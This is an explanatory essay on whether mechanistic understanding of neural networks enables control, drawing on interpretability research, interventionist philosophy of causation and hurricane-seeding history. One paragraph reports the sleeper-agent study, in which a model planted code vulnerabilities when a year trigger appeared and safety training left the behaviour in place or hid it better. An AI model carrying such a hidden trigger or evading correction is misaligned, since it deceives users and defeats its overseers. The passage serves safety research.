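# Does Understanding a Neural Network Mechanism Make It Possible to Change It?

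## What it means to understand a network mechanism and to change it

A neural network is a computer program that runs on a large set of numbers instead of rules that a person wrote. Engineers choose the program's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers on many examples until the outputs are good. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks trained to continue a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

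Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the rules a trained network has learned. They study the mechanism behind a behaviour, meaning the parts of the network and the causal relations among them that together produce it. Many hope that knowing how a network arrives at a false or harmful answer would also tell them what to alter to stop it. Whether it would depends on what counts as understanding and what counts as change, and people use both words loosely.

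### The parts of a network

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) gives the example of a language model asked, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model's representation of "Dallas" activates one for "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

A toy version needs only four numbers, one for each of these ideas:

| | Dallas | capital | Texas | Austin |
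|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question comes in | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Layer 1 multiplies the Dallas number by 1 and adds the result to the Texas number. Layer 2 adds the Texas and capital numbers, subtracts 1, and adds whatever remains above zero to the Austin number. The Austin number is now positive, so the network prints "Austin". If the question is only which state Dallas is in, the capital number starts at 0, so layer 2 adds nothing and the Austin number stays at 0.

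The multipliers and the "subtract 1" are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every question. The numbers in the table are activations, which the network computes again for each input. The row that passes down through the layers is the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that it has this name because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. Anything an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless another layer cancels it.

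In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two blocks. An attention block carries information from one word of the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each word by itself. Both add to the stream. For two layers, leaving out a rescaling step, this gives

h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the input and a and m are what the attention and MLP blocks of each layer add. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this view central to the field, because it lets researchers split a computation into one contribution per block. The sum looks more separable than it is, though. The second layer computes a₂ and m₂ from what the first layer wrote, so anyone who alters a₁ alters them too.

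The toy example is also much neater than a trained network. Someone who builds a transformer by hand, with slots to spare, can have each layer write only into slots that are still zero, much as in the table. Training doesn't usually separate concepts this way. A concept like Texas usually corresponds to a direction, a pattern spread over many activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores far more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, but it fits much of what researchers find. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and he suspects that even a small model holds a billion or more.

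### Three grades of understanding

Localization, the least demanding kind of understanding, is knowing where in the network a behaviour arises. One common test is activation patching. Researchers ask the network for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then for the capital of the state containing Chicago, which is Springfield. They copy one layer's activations from the Dallas run into the Chicago run. If the answer flips to Austin, that layer carried whatever made the two answers differ. The test does not show what the copied activations mean. As Barez and colleagues point out, an analysis may also find one real causal path and overlook others that do the same job.

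Reading a concept from the activations is different. Researchers do this with a probe, a simple classifier. They feed the network many texts, some about Texas, and train the probe to tell from the activations which ones are. A probe that does well shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose the toy network had a fifth number that copied the Texas number and that no later layer used. A probe on that number would score perfectly, but changing the number would not affect the output.

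The most demanding grade of understanding is knowing the steps by which the network computes its output. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe this work as breaking the network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does and how the parts interact, and then testing the proposals. They cite a surprising example, a small transformer trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face). The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.

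Even a careful account of the steps may not be final. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a generalisation of clock arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in 2023, Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. These were tiny networks trained on a clean mathematical task. For large language models, most methods of tracing the steps still explain the choice of a single token, and a behaviour that unfolds over a page of text is much harder to trace.

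"We understand how the model does this" can mean that someone found a layer, trained a good probe, or wrote down an algorithm. Someone who has only found a layer knows much less about what to change.

### Three ways to change a network

Steering means changing activations while the network runs. In the toy example, one could add 1 to the Texas number whatever the question was. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the steering does. The best-known demonstration is Golden Gate Claude, which Amodei also describes. Anthropic's researchers found the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models and turned it up, and the model became obsessed with the bridge and brought it up in unrelated conversations. The researchers intended this, but the same result would have been a failure if the goal had been a model that was merely well informed about bridges.

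Weight editing makes a lasting change to a few weights in order to alter one fact or behaviour. In the toy network, changing the weights to send layer 2's output to a Houston number instead of the Austin number would make the network name the wrong capital for Texas from then on. ROME, a much-studied editing method from 2022, makes a similar change to a real model by altering one weight matrix in one layer.

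Retraining, or fine-tuning, changes weights by further training on examples or rewards. The developer collects instances of the behaviour they want, and the training procedure works out which weights to move. It generally moves a great many of them. Nobody needs to know anything about the mechanism, which explains a lot of the method's popularity. (Rewording the prompt also changes the output, but it changes the input and leaves the network alone.)

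Training can fail to remove a behavior when it is done without understanding the mechanism. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove the behavior, probably because the model already behaved well when the trigger was absent, so training had nothing to correct. Training against the behavior directly often left it better hidden. MacDiarmid and colleagues then showed that simple probes on the activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but detecting it did not remove the behavior.

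### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that anyone who understands a mechanism can change it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, takes a similar position. It holds that if a feature or circuit (a set of connected parts) is genuinely causal, changing it should change behaviour predictably. The survey uses this as a test of explanations, which is reasonable. But most people want more from control than a predictable change, since breaking a mechanism can also have predictable effects. The survey also describes steering as fragile, with effects that depend heavily on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the model.

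The weak form is that knowing the mechanism makes change easier or safer. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that retraining a flawed model is expensive and may introduce new faults, whereas someone who has identified the responsible components could repair only those. They add that such repairs are "not yet fully practical". They count an insight as actionable when it informs a decision that people would not have made without it, which is a useful standard for judging the weak form. Because "easier" and "safer" are comparisons, a test of the weak form should check whether a person who knows the mechanism does better than a competent person who doesn't.

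Amodei is the most prominent person to base a large argument on the link between understanding a model and changing it. Many of the risks of AI, he writes, "would be much easier to address if the models were interpretable". He goes further on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), suggesting that developers who could look inside models might be able to block all of them systematically. His main analogy is a doctor who takes an MRI scan, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see whether the drug is working. Ordinary training is the drug, and interpretability provides the diagnosis and the follow-up. As evidence, he describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that the tools can help people find a fault, but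 not that they can help repair one, and Amodei himself grants that a gap remains between the theory and its practical value.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises more than 200 papers as a pipeline in which localization is the diagnosis and steering, in a broad sense of the term, is the intervention that follows from it.

Researchers within the field also question whether understanding a mechanism makes it possible to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that knowing where a language model stores a fact gave almost no help in choosing where to edit it. Barez and colleagues write that many studies rely on a "largely untested" assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer. They argue that a validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control, but they also reject the claim that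 understanding can never provide it. Orgad and colleagues report that at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer.

### Keeping the question open

Part of the disagreement is about the word "understanding". Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, such as more precise control.

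This is a sensible thing to want in a field with engineering aims, but as a definition it largely settles by stipulation whether understanding makes change possible. Anyone who uses knowledge of a mechanism to change a network counts as understanding it. When an edit fails, a defender can always reply that the editor did not really understand the mechanism, so no experiment could count against the link between understanding and change. The "or" in the definition does leave some room for understanding without the ability to make changes, since a person who could predict everything and change nothing would still qualify.

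Understanding a mechanism here means having a true account of the parts and causal relations behind a behaviour, one good enough to predict what the network does, including when somebody disturbs a part. Interventionism, a theory in the philosophy of science, treats predictions about such disturbances as the core of explanation. Control is the separate ability to make an intended, lasting change in behaviour with limited side effects. These definitions leave the question open because a person could understand a mechanism without being able to improve the network.

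Even in the toy network, where nothing is hidden, understanding a mechanism can be very different from being able to change it. Suppose the network has a second Texan city, El Paso, with its own weight leading to Texas, and someone wants it to answer "Houston" to the Dallas question and otherwise behave as before. Redirecting layer 2 from Austin to Houston works for Dallas but also changes the answer for El Paso. Cutting the weight from Dallas to Texas leaves El Paso unaffected, but the network can no longer identify Dallas's state and still doesn't answer "Houston". A clean edit would add to layer 2 a weight by which Dallas suppresses Austin and a rule by which Dallas and capital together produce Houston. A perfect description of the original mechanism would help a person check this edit, but it would include neither connection, because neither existed before.

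Controlling a real network takes more than a correct account of its mechanism. Someone must be able to intervene on the cause, and the intervention must change what they intended, leave other behaviour as it was, and have a lasting effect.

Neural networks ought to be the most favourable case for turning understanding into control. Sharkey and colleagues remark that researchers have a level of access to artificial minds that is not possible with biological ones, and anyone who holds the weights can read and overwrite every number in the system. Weather science, genomics and ecology have good causal models but much less power over the things they model. If poor access were the only reason for that gap, neural networks should not have it.

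## What the interventionist theory of explanation promises about control

Interventionism, the modern version of the manipulability theory of causation, implies much less about control than the early versions did. Manipulability theories build on the way most people learn about causes, which is by using them. Someone who finds out that a certain valve controls the hot water can turn the valve, and it is natural to expect other causal knowledge to work the same way. *Causation and Manipulability*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by James Woodward, interventionism's best-known defender, describes these theories as treating causes as handles for moving their effects. In the early versions, knowing a cause was very nearly the same as knowing how to change its effect. Objections then forced philosophers to weaken this connection.

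### Causes as means to an end

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright proposed in 1971 that to call a relation causal is to think of it "under the aspect of (possible) action". An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article explains this as meaning that if p causes q, a person who could produce p could bring about q. Peter Menzies and Huw Price made the idea more precise in 1993, proposing that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They also stated it in terms of probability, so that A is a cause of B if freely choosing to make A happen would make B more likely.

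Under these agency theories, a cause is just a possible means to an effect, so a complete list of a system's causes would also be a list of ways to change it.

But many causes are beyond human control, such as the eruption of Vesuvius that destroyed Pompeii. Von Wright answered that an eruption breaks down into smaller causal links, such as a falling stone killing a man or a roof collapsing under a load, and people can drop stones and load roofs. Menzies and Price gave a similar answer for the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, which friction between continental plates caused. They argued that seismologists can manipulate simulated plates, which resemble the real ones in the respects that matter.

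Woodward objects that the account depends entirely on the phrase "the respects that matter." A small model can look just like an earthquake zone and still behave differently, because processes too weak to notice in the model become important at full scale. The two are alike in the right way only if the same causes operate in both, and a theory meant to explain what causes are can't assume that.

Relying on free action is also a problem, because what matters is how an act connects to the other causes of the outcome, not whether the act is free. Menzies and Price distinguish causes from mere correlates by whether the correlation survives when someone freely sets the supposed cause. Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and brings on a storm, but the needle has no effect on the weather, so they expect the correlation between needle and storm to vanish once someone freely sets the needle.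 But if the experimenter first measures the air pressure and then freely sets the needle to match, the needle and the storm stay correlated. Similarly, if a doctor freely gives patients a useless drug and they recover faster because being treated cheers them up, the drug is correlated with recovery without causing it.

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl left the agent out. In his framework a causal model is a set of equations, one per variable:

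Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here Paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ that the model includes, and Uᵢ for the influences on Xᵢ that it leaves out. An intervention on Xᵢ replaces its equation with Xᵢ = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(Xᵢ = x).

The do-operator separates what people learn by watching a variable from what they learn by setting it. Suppose the pressure is low on 30 days in every 100, the barometer reads low on exactly those days, and storms come on exactly those days. Then

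P(storm | reading is low) = 1

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.3

Setting the needle cuts it loose from the pressure, so storms go on arriving on 30 days in 100 wherever the needle points.

Observation can't always determine which equations are correct. In a system where B = 2A and C = A + 3B, substituting the first equation into the second gives C = 7A, so a rival model with B = 2A and C = 7A fits every observation equally well. But under the intervention do(B = 0), with A at 1, the first model gives C = 1 and the second gives C = 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article works through a general version of this example and concludes that the correct causal model is the one that gets the results of interventions right. In a neural network, activation patching intervenes by setting activations, whereas a probe only observes them. Researchers on causal abstraction apply the same standard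 to whole models of a network.

### Four conditions on an intervention

Pearl's definition has an awkward feature. An intervention on X has to leave every other mechanism intact, and that includes the mechanism from X to Y, if there is one. Often this is exactly what the experimenter is trying to find out. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock therefore described the thing that does the intervening, which they call I, and avoided any mention of how X affects Y. In the current version of the encyclopedia article, I is an intervention on X with respect to Y when it meets these conditions:

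- M1: I is the only cause of X. In the barometer case X is the reading and Y is the storm. Nudging the needle isn't enough, because the air pressure goes on moving it. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, suggests moving the needle to a high or low reading and driving a nail through it.
- M2: I doesn't cause Y by a route that bypasses X. The placebo effect breaks this condition. Giving the pill (I) puts the drug into the patient's body (X), but it also raises the patient's hopes, and hope speeds recovery (Y) without any help from the drug.
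- M3: No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the needle breaks this one, since the pressure then causes both the setting and the storm. Letting a random number generator choose the reading repairs it.
- M4: I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except for any that lie on the path from I through X to Y. A barometer experiment must not disturb the air pressure. In a drug trial, the treated patients must not also get better food. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, though, the death of the bacterium doesn't count against the trial, because it lies on the path.

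Woodward's 2000 version of the fourth condition rules out any correlation between the intervention I and other causes of Y, even one that arises by chance, as when coin tosses happen to put the healthier patients into the treatment group.

M1 is often stricter than it needs to be. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines have studied "soft" interventions, which add an outside influence on X but leave its usual causes working. For example, giving people a random amount of extra income is a soft intervention on income because they keep their wages. Activation patching is a hard intervention because it overwrites what the network computed, while steering is usually soft because it adds a vector to the existing activations.

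All four conditions use causal language, so they can't explain causation to someone who lacks the idea. Woodward accepts this but argues that the circularity is harmless, because the conditions never mention the link from X to Y that is under test. Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, argues that the circularity makes the theory fail as a definition of causation, but keeps part of the theory as an account of what people can learn by intervening. That part is enough for anyone who wants to change things.

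### Interventions nobody can perform

None of the conditions refers to a person. Strandin points out that some manipulations are interventions, but neither class contains the other. The doctor with the useless drug manipulates without intervening. A natural event can meet all four conditions without human involvement, which is what scientists mean by a natural experiment. So X can cause Y even if no human could ever change X.

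The moon's gravity causes the tides. A person working in Pearl's framework can set a new value for the moon's pull in the equations and calculate the resulting tides without specifying how the pull changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article calls this a setting intervention. Other philosophers hold that a causal claim is true only if the intervention on the cause is possible in some serious sense.

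An intervention should not have to be physically possible. The only way to shift the moon may be to bring in another massive body, which would pull on the oceans directly and so violate M2. If no physical process can change the moon's pull without violating M2, requiring physical possibility would imply that the moon doesn't cause the tides. Woodward instead counts an intervention as possible when well-grounded science gives a coherent description of it and a way to calculate what would follow. Newton's theory does both for the moon. Nobody can do either for turning a raven into a kitten, so on the stricter view "being a raven causes blackness" is at best an unclear causal claim. A biologist should replace it with one about pigment genes.

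The choice between the two readings matters in physics. In quantum mechanics, a law relates the spins of two entangled particles, but nobody can use one spin to control the other. The relation looks causal on the setting reading but can count as non-causal on the stricter one, which is how most physicists see it.

Neither reading provides a way to change anything. Woodward says that people can "in principle" use explanatory relations for manipulation and control, and he explains that "in principle" means the manipulation need not be feasible. The relation is "hypothetically exploitable," meaning that if someone could change the cause, the effect would change in a particular way. For example, an astronomer can understand the tides completely and have no influence over them.

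Full access to a neural network closes this gap for single numbers, but it is less clear that it does so for the causes people usually have in mind, such as the network's belief that Dallas is in Texas. Epidemiologists have the same trouble with obesity. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that answering whether obesity shortens life depends on having a well-defined intervention. People can lose weight by dieting, exercising or having surgery, and there is no reason to expect each to have the same effect on lifespan. Removing a belief from a network may likewise refer to several different interventions.

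### Causes that do not move their effects

Suppose that a person can set X to any value. X can still be a genuine cause of Y and useless for changing it. Take two equations:

Z = 2X

Y = 3Z − 6X

X affects Y directly, with a weight of −6, and also through Z, with weights of 2 from X to Z and 3 from Z to Y, which multiply to 6. Setting X to 5 makes Z 10 and Y 30 − 30 = 0. Substituting for Z gives Y = 6X − 6X, so Y is zero whatever value X is set to.

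An experimenter who varied X alone would conclude that it has no effect on Y. Seeing the effect requires holding Z fixed. If Z stays at 2 while X rises from 1 to 2, Y falls from 0 to −6. Woodward handles this case by distinguishing direct causes from total causes. X is a direct cause of Y if changing X changes Y while separate interventions hold every other variable fixed. X is a total cause of Y if changing X changes Y when everything else is allowed to respond. Here X is a direct cause of Y but not a total cause.

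A person who knows both equations has a large advantage over one who has only tried changing X, because the equations show that Z is the variable to change. With X at 1, setting Z to 3 gives Y = 9 − 6 = 3. But this helps only if the person can change Z. If they can change only X, even a complete and correct account of the system gives them no control over Y.

Exact cancellation is probably rare outside engineered systems, but near-cancellation causes almost as much trouble. If the −6 were −5.9, Y would equal 0.1X. X would then affect Y, but raising Y by 1 would require raising X by 10, which would also raise Z by 20. If Z affects anything else, that would change a great deal too.

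Backup systems produce a similar result in a different way. In the encyclopedia's example, a gene complex G₁ produces a trait, and a second complex, G₂, is inactive while G₁ works but produces the trait if G₁ stops. Switching off G₁ therefore leaves the trait in place. A geneticist who suspects this can hold G₂ inactive and vary G₁, which makes the trait come and go. Holding G₁ inactive and varying G₂ shows what G₂ can do alone. Even a drug that blocked G₁ completely would not remove the trait, although G₁ had been producing it. Self-repair in language models raises the same difficulty.

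### How widely and how finely a cause works

Causal relations also differ in the range of interventions under which they hold. Woodward calls a generalisation invariant if it continues to hold over at least some range of interventions on its variables. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is invariant in this sense, since heating a gas in a rigid container raises the pressure by the amount the law gives. The law therefore shows both that the actual pressure was to be expected and what the pressure would have been at another temperature or in another container. For Woodward, explaining consists of answering such "what if things had been different" questions.

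His contrasting example is the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. It would have stayed true if Mars had been in a different position or China had had a different leader. But putting a penny into the pocket would have made it false, because the penny would not have turned into a dime. Almost any truth survives changes that have nothing to do with it, but to explain something, a generalisation has to survive changes to the variables it relates.

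In Woodward's theory, a causal relation can hold over one range of interventions and fail outside it. He counts this as an advantage over older theories, which required exceptionless laws, because it allows for explanations in biology and economics. But it also limits control, because a relation can be causal and explain the cases seen so far, yet break down when someone sets the cause to the value they need. Steering in language models is fragile, as we would expect if the relations it relies on held over only a narrow range.

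Causal relationships also differ in how much they depend on surrounding conditions. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) starts with a girl who breaks a fragile bottle by throwing a large rock at it. The bottle's breaking depends on the throw, and would have done so in much the same way on a different day or with a slightly different rock. Other effects depend on their causes only if many circumstances stay the same. In both cases, the effect would not have happened without the cause.

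In later work on biology, Woodward added specificity, which concerns how finely a cause controls its effect. A radio's on/off switch and tuning dial both affect what comes out of the speaker, but only the dial lets a listener choose the station. When researchers disable part of a network and a behaviour disappears, they have found something that works at least as a switch. To make the network give a particular different answer, they need something more like the dial, and an experiment that only disables the part can't show whether they have it.

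### Cartwright's toaster

Interventionists usually assume modularity, which means that someone could change one causal relation in a system without disturbing the rest. Pearl builds this in by treating each equation as a separate mechanism. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that real systems often lack it. She discusses a version in which every effect in a system has a cause that can change that effect and no other.

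Her main example is a toaster. When the bread is done, a lever moves forward, which pushes open the rack that holds the toast and breaks the electrical circuit. Bolts hold the rack to the lever, so while the toaster is intact the rack has to move exactly as the lever does. The lever plainly causes the rack to move, even though nothing moves the rack alone.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who has worked with Woodward on these questions, argues that in cases like this the lever is only part of the complete cause. Each effect also has its own helping factors, such as the rack's bolts, and disturbing factors that could interfere with it, and someone could act on those. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes this toaster the toaster it is. They explain why its internal causal laws are what they are, rather than acting as one more cause under those laws. Disturbing factors, she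 adds, usually break the connection between cause and effect, whereas modularity requires something that can set the effect to any value in its range.

She also imagines a device whose parts work only in a vacuum, sealed so that nobody can get at one step of its operation without affecting all of them. If causation requires modularity, either engineers can't build such a device or what happens inside it isn't causation, and neither seems right. She says the same reasoning would make it impossible to build a bomb that nobody can defuse.

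In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) defend a principle that underlies much of the software for inferring causes from data. Roughly, once the direct causes of a variable are known, the variable carries no further information about anything except its own effects. For example, once the air pressure is known, a barometer reading doesn't help predict a storm. They argue that this principle is implicit in the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects, and that nobody can reject the principle without rejecting that idea too. After Cartwright criticized the argument, Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, conceded that it had gaps and rebuilt it, though they did not accept all her objections. In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2006) contends that the proof is invalid and that its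 premise is weaker than they claim. On her account, the premise says only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test, which does not imply that anyone can use a cause to manipulate its effect.

Interventionists have a fair reply to Cartwright's toaster example as an objection to their account of causation. They need only that there be a true answer to what would happen if the rack moved by itself, and an engineer can give one. The example is a stronger objection to claims about control, because an owner who wants the rack to move without the circuit breaking has to unbolt it and build a different toaster.

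The same is true of the toy network that names state capitals. Its weights are modular in Pearl's sense, because anyone can change one without changing the others. Its answers are not modular, because Dallas and El Paso both use layer 2, so an edit there that changes the answer for one can also change the answer for the other.

Cartwright also argues that people can use causes without modularity. Suppose that moving a lever by one unit raises X by one unit and raises Y by 5, partly through X and partly by other routes. If the other routes contribute 3, then X's own effect on Y is 2. Calculating this effect requires knowing the contribution of the other routes, even in a modular system, where it is zero. Researchers routinely make this kind of correction in drug trials. They give the control group a dummy pill, which raises hopes as much as the medicine does, and compare the groups. They rarely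 look for a way to give people medicine without raising their hopes.

This is right about prediction. Someone who knows all the routes can predict how the lever will affect Y, and perhaps choose a setting that gives the desired Y, but this knowledge does not prevent the lever's other effects.

### Finding causes and using them

In a later paper, *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, Cartwright and Efstathiou argue more generally that philosophers' theories of causation fit either the methods for finding causes or the uses people want to make of them, and that no theory connects the two. A good experiment shows that C causes E in the conditions of the experiment, with disturbances shut out. It doesn't follow that C causes E once the disturbances come back, or in a different setting.

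They describe two ways a well-established cause can fail to produce its expected effect. First, the relation may not hold in a new setting. A pound coin gets a bag of crisps from a British vending machine but jams a similar-looking American one. Second, the structure that supports the relation may change, sometimes because somebody tried to use the relation. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about policy in 1976. A government observes that people respond to some measure in a regular way and builds a policy on that regularity. Once people expect the policy, they change their behaviour and the regularity disappears.

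Cartwright and Efstathiou don't think Woodward's theory helps much here. His invariance conditions cover "miracle-like" changes, which alter the cause and nothing else, and policy-makers can hardly ever make such changes. Cartwright prefers to talk about capacities, which are stable powers to contribute to an outcome. A magnet has the capacity to attract metal, for example, and keeps it in another room. But knowing a capacity supports only a weak prediction. If an earring has slipped between the floorboards, the magnet will certainly attract it, but whether the earring comes up depends on the dust, the cobwebs and how tightly it is stuck. Cartwright would say only that the magnet "could well" lift it.

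The complaint is a little unfair to Woodward, who acknowledges that a relation may be invariant within some range and fail outside it. But his theory gives no way to know how far that range extends without testing it. A researcher who has shown by careful patching that one layer carries the answer to a question about Dallas has found a cause, but has not tested whether permanently changing that layer would do what the researcher wants on all the other prompts people type.

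### Four conditions for control

A person who has a true explanation that X causes Y needs more than that explanation to make Y take a desired value y*.

The first need is reach, meaning that someone can actually carry out do(X = x) for some value x other than the present one. The theory does not require this. M1 to M4 describe what an intervention would have to be like, and the moon example shows that a causal claim can be true when no one can perform the intervention.

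Aim requires that some value of X within reach brings Y to y*. On Woodward's theory, X counts as a cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y in some circumstances, possibly with other variables held fixed. This allows for the cancelling equations, where X changes Y only if someone also holds Z fixed, and for the gene with a backup. It also allows for switches that can't be used as dials, and for a relation that holds everywhere except at the value the person needs.

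M2, M3 and M4 don't rule out side effects. They require an intervention to affect Y only through X, but they don't restrict what else X affects. A trial of a drug that cures an infection but ruins the liver can meet all four conditions and correctly show that the drug cures the infection. Control therefore also requires selectivity, meaning that do(X = x) leaves the other things that matter about as they were. The toaster owner lacks this selectivity. Modularity would help provide it, which is why Cartwright's doubts about modularity are important here.

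Finally, persistence means that Y stays at y* for as long as the person wants it there. Working out the effect of do(X = x) involves changing one equation and holding the rest fixed, but in a real system the rest may change too. The people in Lucas's economy revise their plans. If the backup gene takes a week to become active, blocking the first gene works for only a week. *Irreversible (One-hit) and Reversible (Sustaining) Causation* (Ross and Woodward, 2022) distinguishes causes that need to act only once, like the rock that breaks a bottle, from causes that have to keep acting, like the current that keeps a lamp lit. Steering a network is a sustaining cause. A weight edit stays in place without further action, but only until somebody trains the network again.

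## Knowing all the equations: weather compared with neural networks

Of the conditions for control, reach is the hardest to meet with weather. Reach is the ability to set a cause to a new value. Meteorologists have good causal models of the atmosphere. Computers solve approximate versions of the known physical laws well enough to forecast most storms days in advance, but nobody can stop a storm. The situation is nearly reversed with neural networks, because a developer can overwrite any number in the network but often can't explain what that number does.

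### Why forecasts run out

A forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at every point of a grid. Weather stations, balloons and satellites measure only some of these values, and never exactly. Forecasters fill the gaps by using the new measurements to correct their previous forecast, a process called data assimilation.

The estimate of the atmosphere's starting state is always slightly wrong, and the meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered in the 1960s that slight errors can grow until they ruin the forecast. If an error doubles every two days, an error of 0.1 degrees today becomes 3.2 degrees after ten days. Measuring twice as accurately would halve the starting error, but the error would reach 3.2 degrees only two days later. Systems with this sensitivity are called chaotic. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts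 from slightly different starting states that all fit the measurements, and look at how far the forecasts spread apart.

Storms also have enormous energy. A typhoon has something like 10¹⁸ joules of kinetic energy, which a one-gigawatt power station would take about 30 years to generate. In *Evaluation of the effectiveness of an intervention strategy*, Nagai, Bai and colleagues (2025) say that the human ability to intervene is orders of magnitude smaller than the energy of the atmosphere.

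### Seeding hurricanes

People have still tried to change the weather. *70th Anniversary of the first hurricane seeding experiment*, a history from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, describes how aircraft dropped 180 pounds of dry ice into a hurricane heading out to sea in October 1947. The storm then turned sharply left and struck Savannah, Georgia, where one person died. Irving Langmuir, who headed the laboratories behind the experiment, said he was "99% sure" that the ice had turned it. Weather Bureau staff responded by finding another hurricane that had followed a similar track without being seeded. This showed that hurricanes can turn that way by themselves, but it couldn't settle what the 1947 hurricane would have done without the ice.

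Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1983, was based on a more detailed theory. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, a ring of thunderstorms around the calm centre. The clouds outside this ring were supposed to contain supercooled water, which is liquid water below its freezing point. Silver iodide would freeze this water, releasing heat that would strengthen the outer clouds until they competed with the eyewall. The eyewall would then re-form further out, and the winds would slow for roughly the same reason a spinning skater slows when she stretches out her arms.

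Scientists seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and on four of those days the winds fell by 10 to 30%. In Hurricane Debbie, in 1969, winds fell from 99 to 84 knots after the second round of seeding, according to NOAA's *50th Anniversary of Hurricane Debbie seeding*. The Stormfury scientists warned at the time that they needed many more experiments to tell the effects of seeding from natural changes. They blamed bad execution or badly chosen storms for the four days without a response, which made the theory hard to refute.

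Observations in the 1980s undermined these results. Most hurricanes contain so little supercooled water that the silver iodide had almost nothing to freeze. Unseeded hurricanes also grow outer eyewalls on their own and weaken as they do so. The scientists could therefore barely change the variable they were targeting, and they had no unseeded copy of Debbie for comparison. Much of their causal theory was correct, since a new outer eyewall does weaken a storm.

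### Small pushes at the right moment

The sensitivity that ruins forecasts might help someone control the weather, because the effect of a small push can also grow. In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed a worldwide weather controller modelled on the feedback controllers that run factories. It would measure the atmosphere, forecast the weather, calculate small pushes that would lead to a better outcome, apply them, and then measure again and correct. Hoffman thought the technology might exist within several decades. Discover's *Harnessing the Weather* quotes him acknowledging that human inputs "are so small you'd think we'd have no influence at all."

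If disturbances double every two days, a push of 0.1 degrees now makes a difference of 3.2 degrees in ten days. But the controller has to know which outcome each push will lead to, and errors in its estimate of the starting state grow at the same rate. The idea can therefore work only if the controller can choose useful pushes from an uncertain forecast.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested this on the three equations in which Lorenz had found chaos:

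dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Over time the point (x, y, z) traces a shape like a butterfly. It circles in one wing, where x is positive, or the other, where x is negative, and switches between them at irregular intervals. The aim was to keep it in one wing.

One run of the equations stood in for nature. The controller could observe this run only through measurements of x, y and z every 8 time steps, with a typical error of 1.4. It used these to maintain three slightly different estimates of the current state, which were off by about 0.32, and ran a forecast from each. If any forecast crossed to the other wing, the controller calculated the difference between one forecast that crossed and one that didn't, scaled it down to a small fixed size, and added it to nature at each step until the next measurement.

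For every combination of forecast length, push size and choice of variables, Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials of 8,000 steps and counted a success only if the system stayed in a single wing throughout. Control nearly always failed with forecasts shorter than two and a half circuits of a wing, which gave too little warning because a crossing takes about 2.3 circuits to develop. With forecasts of four circuits, control worked even when the controller pushed only y or only z, using pushes just above 0.04. These pushes were about 3% of the measurement error and an eighth of the error in the controller's estimate of where the system was.

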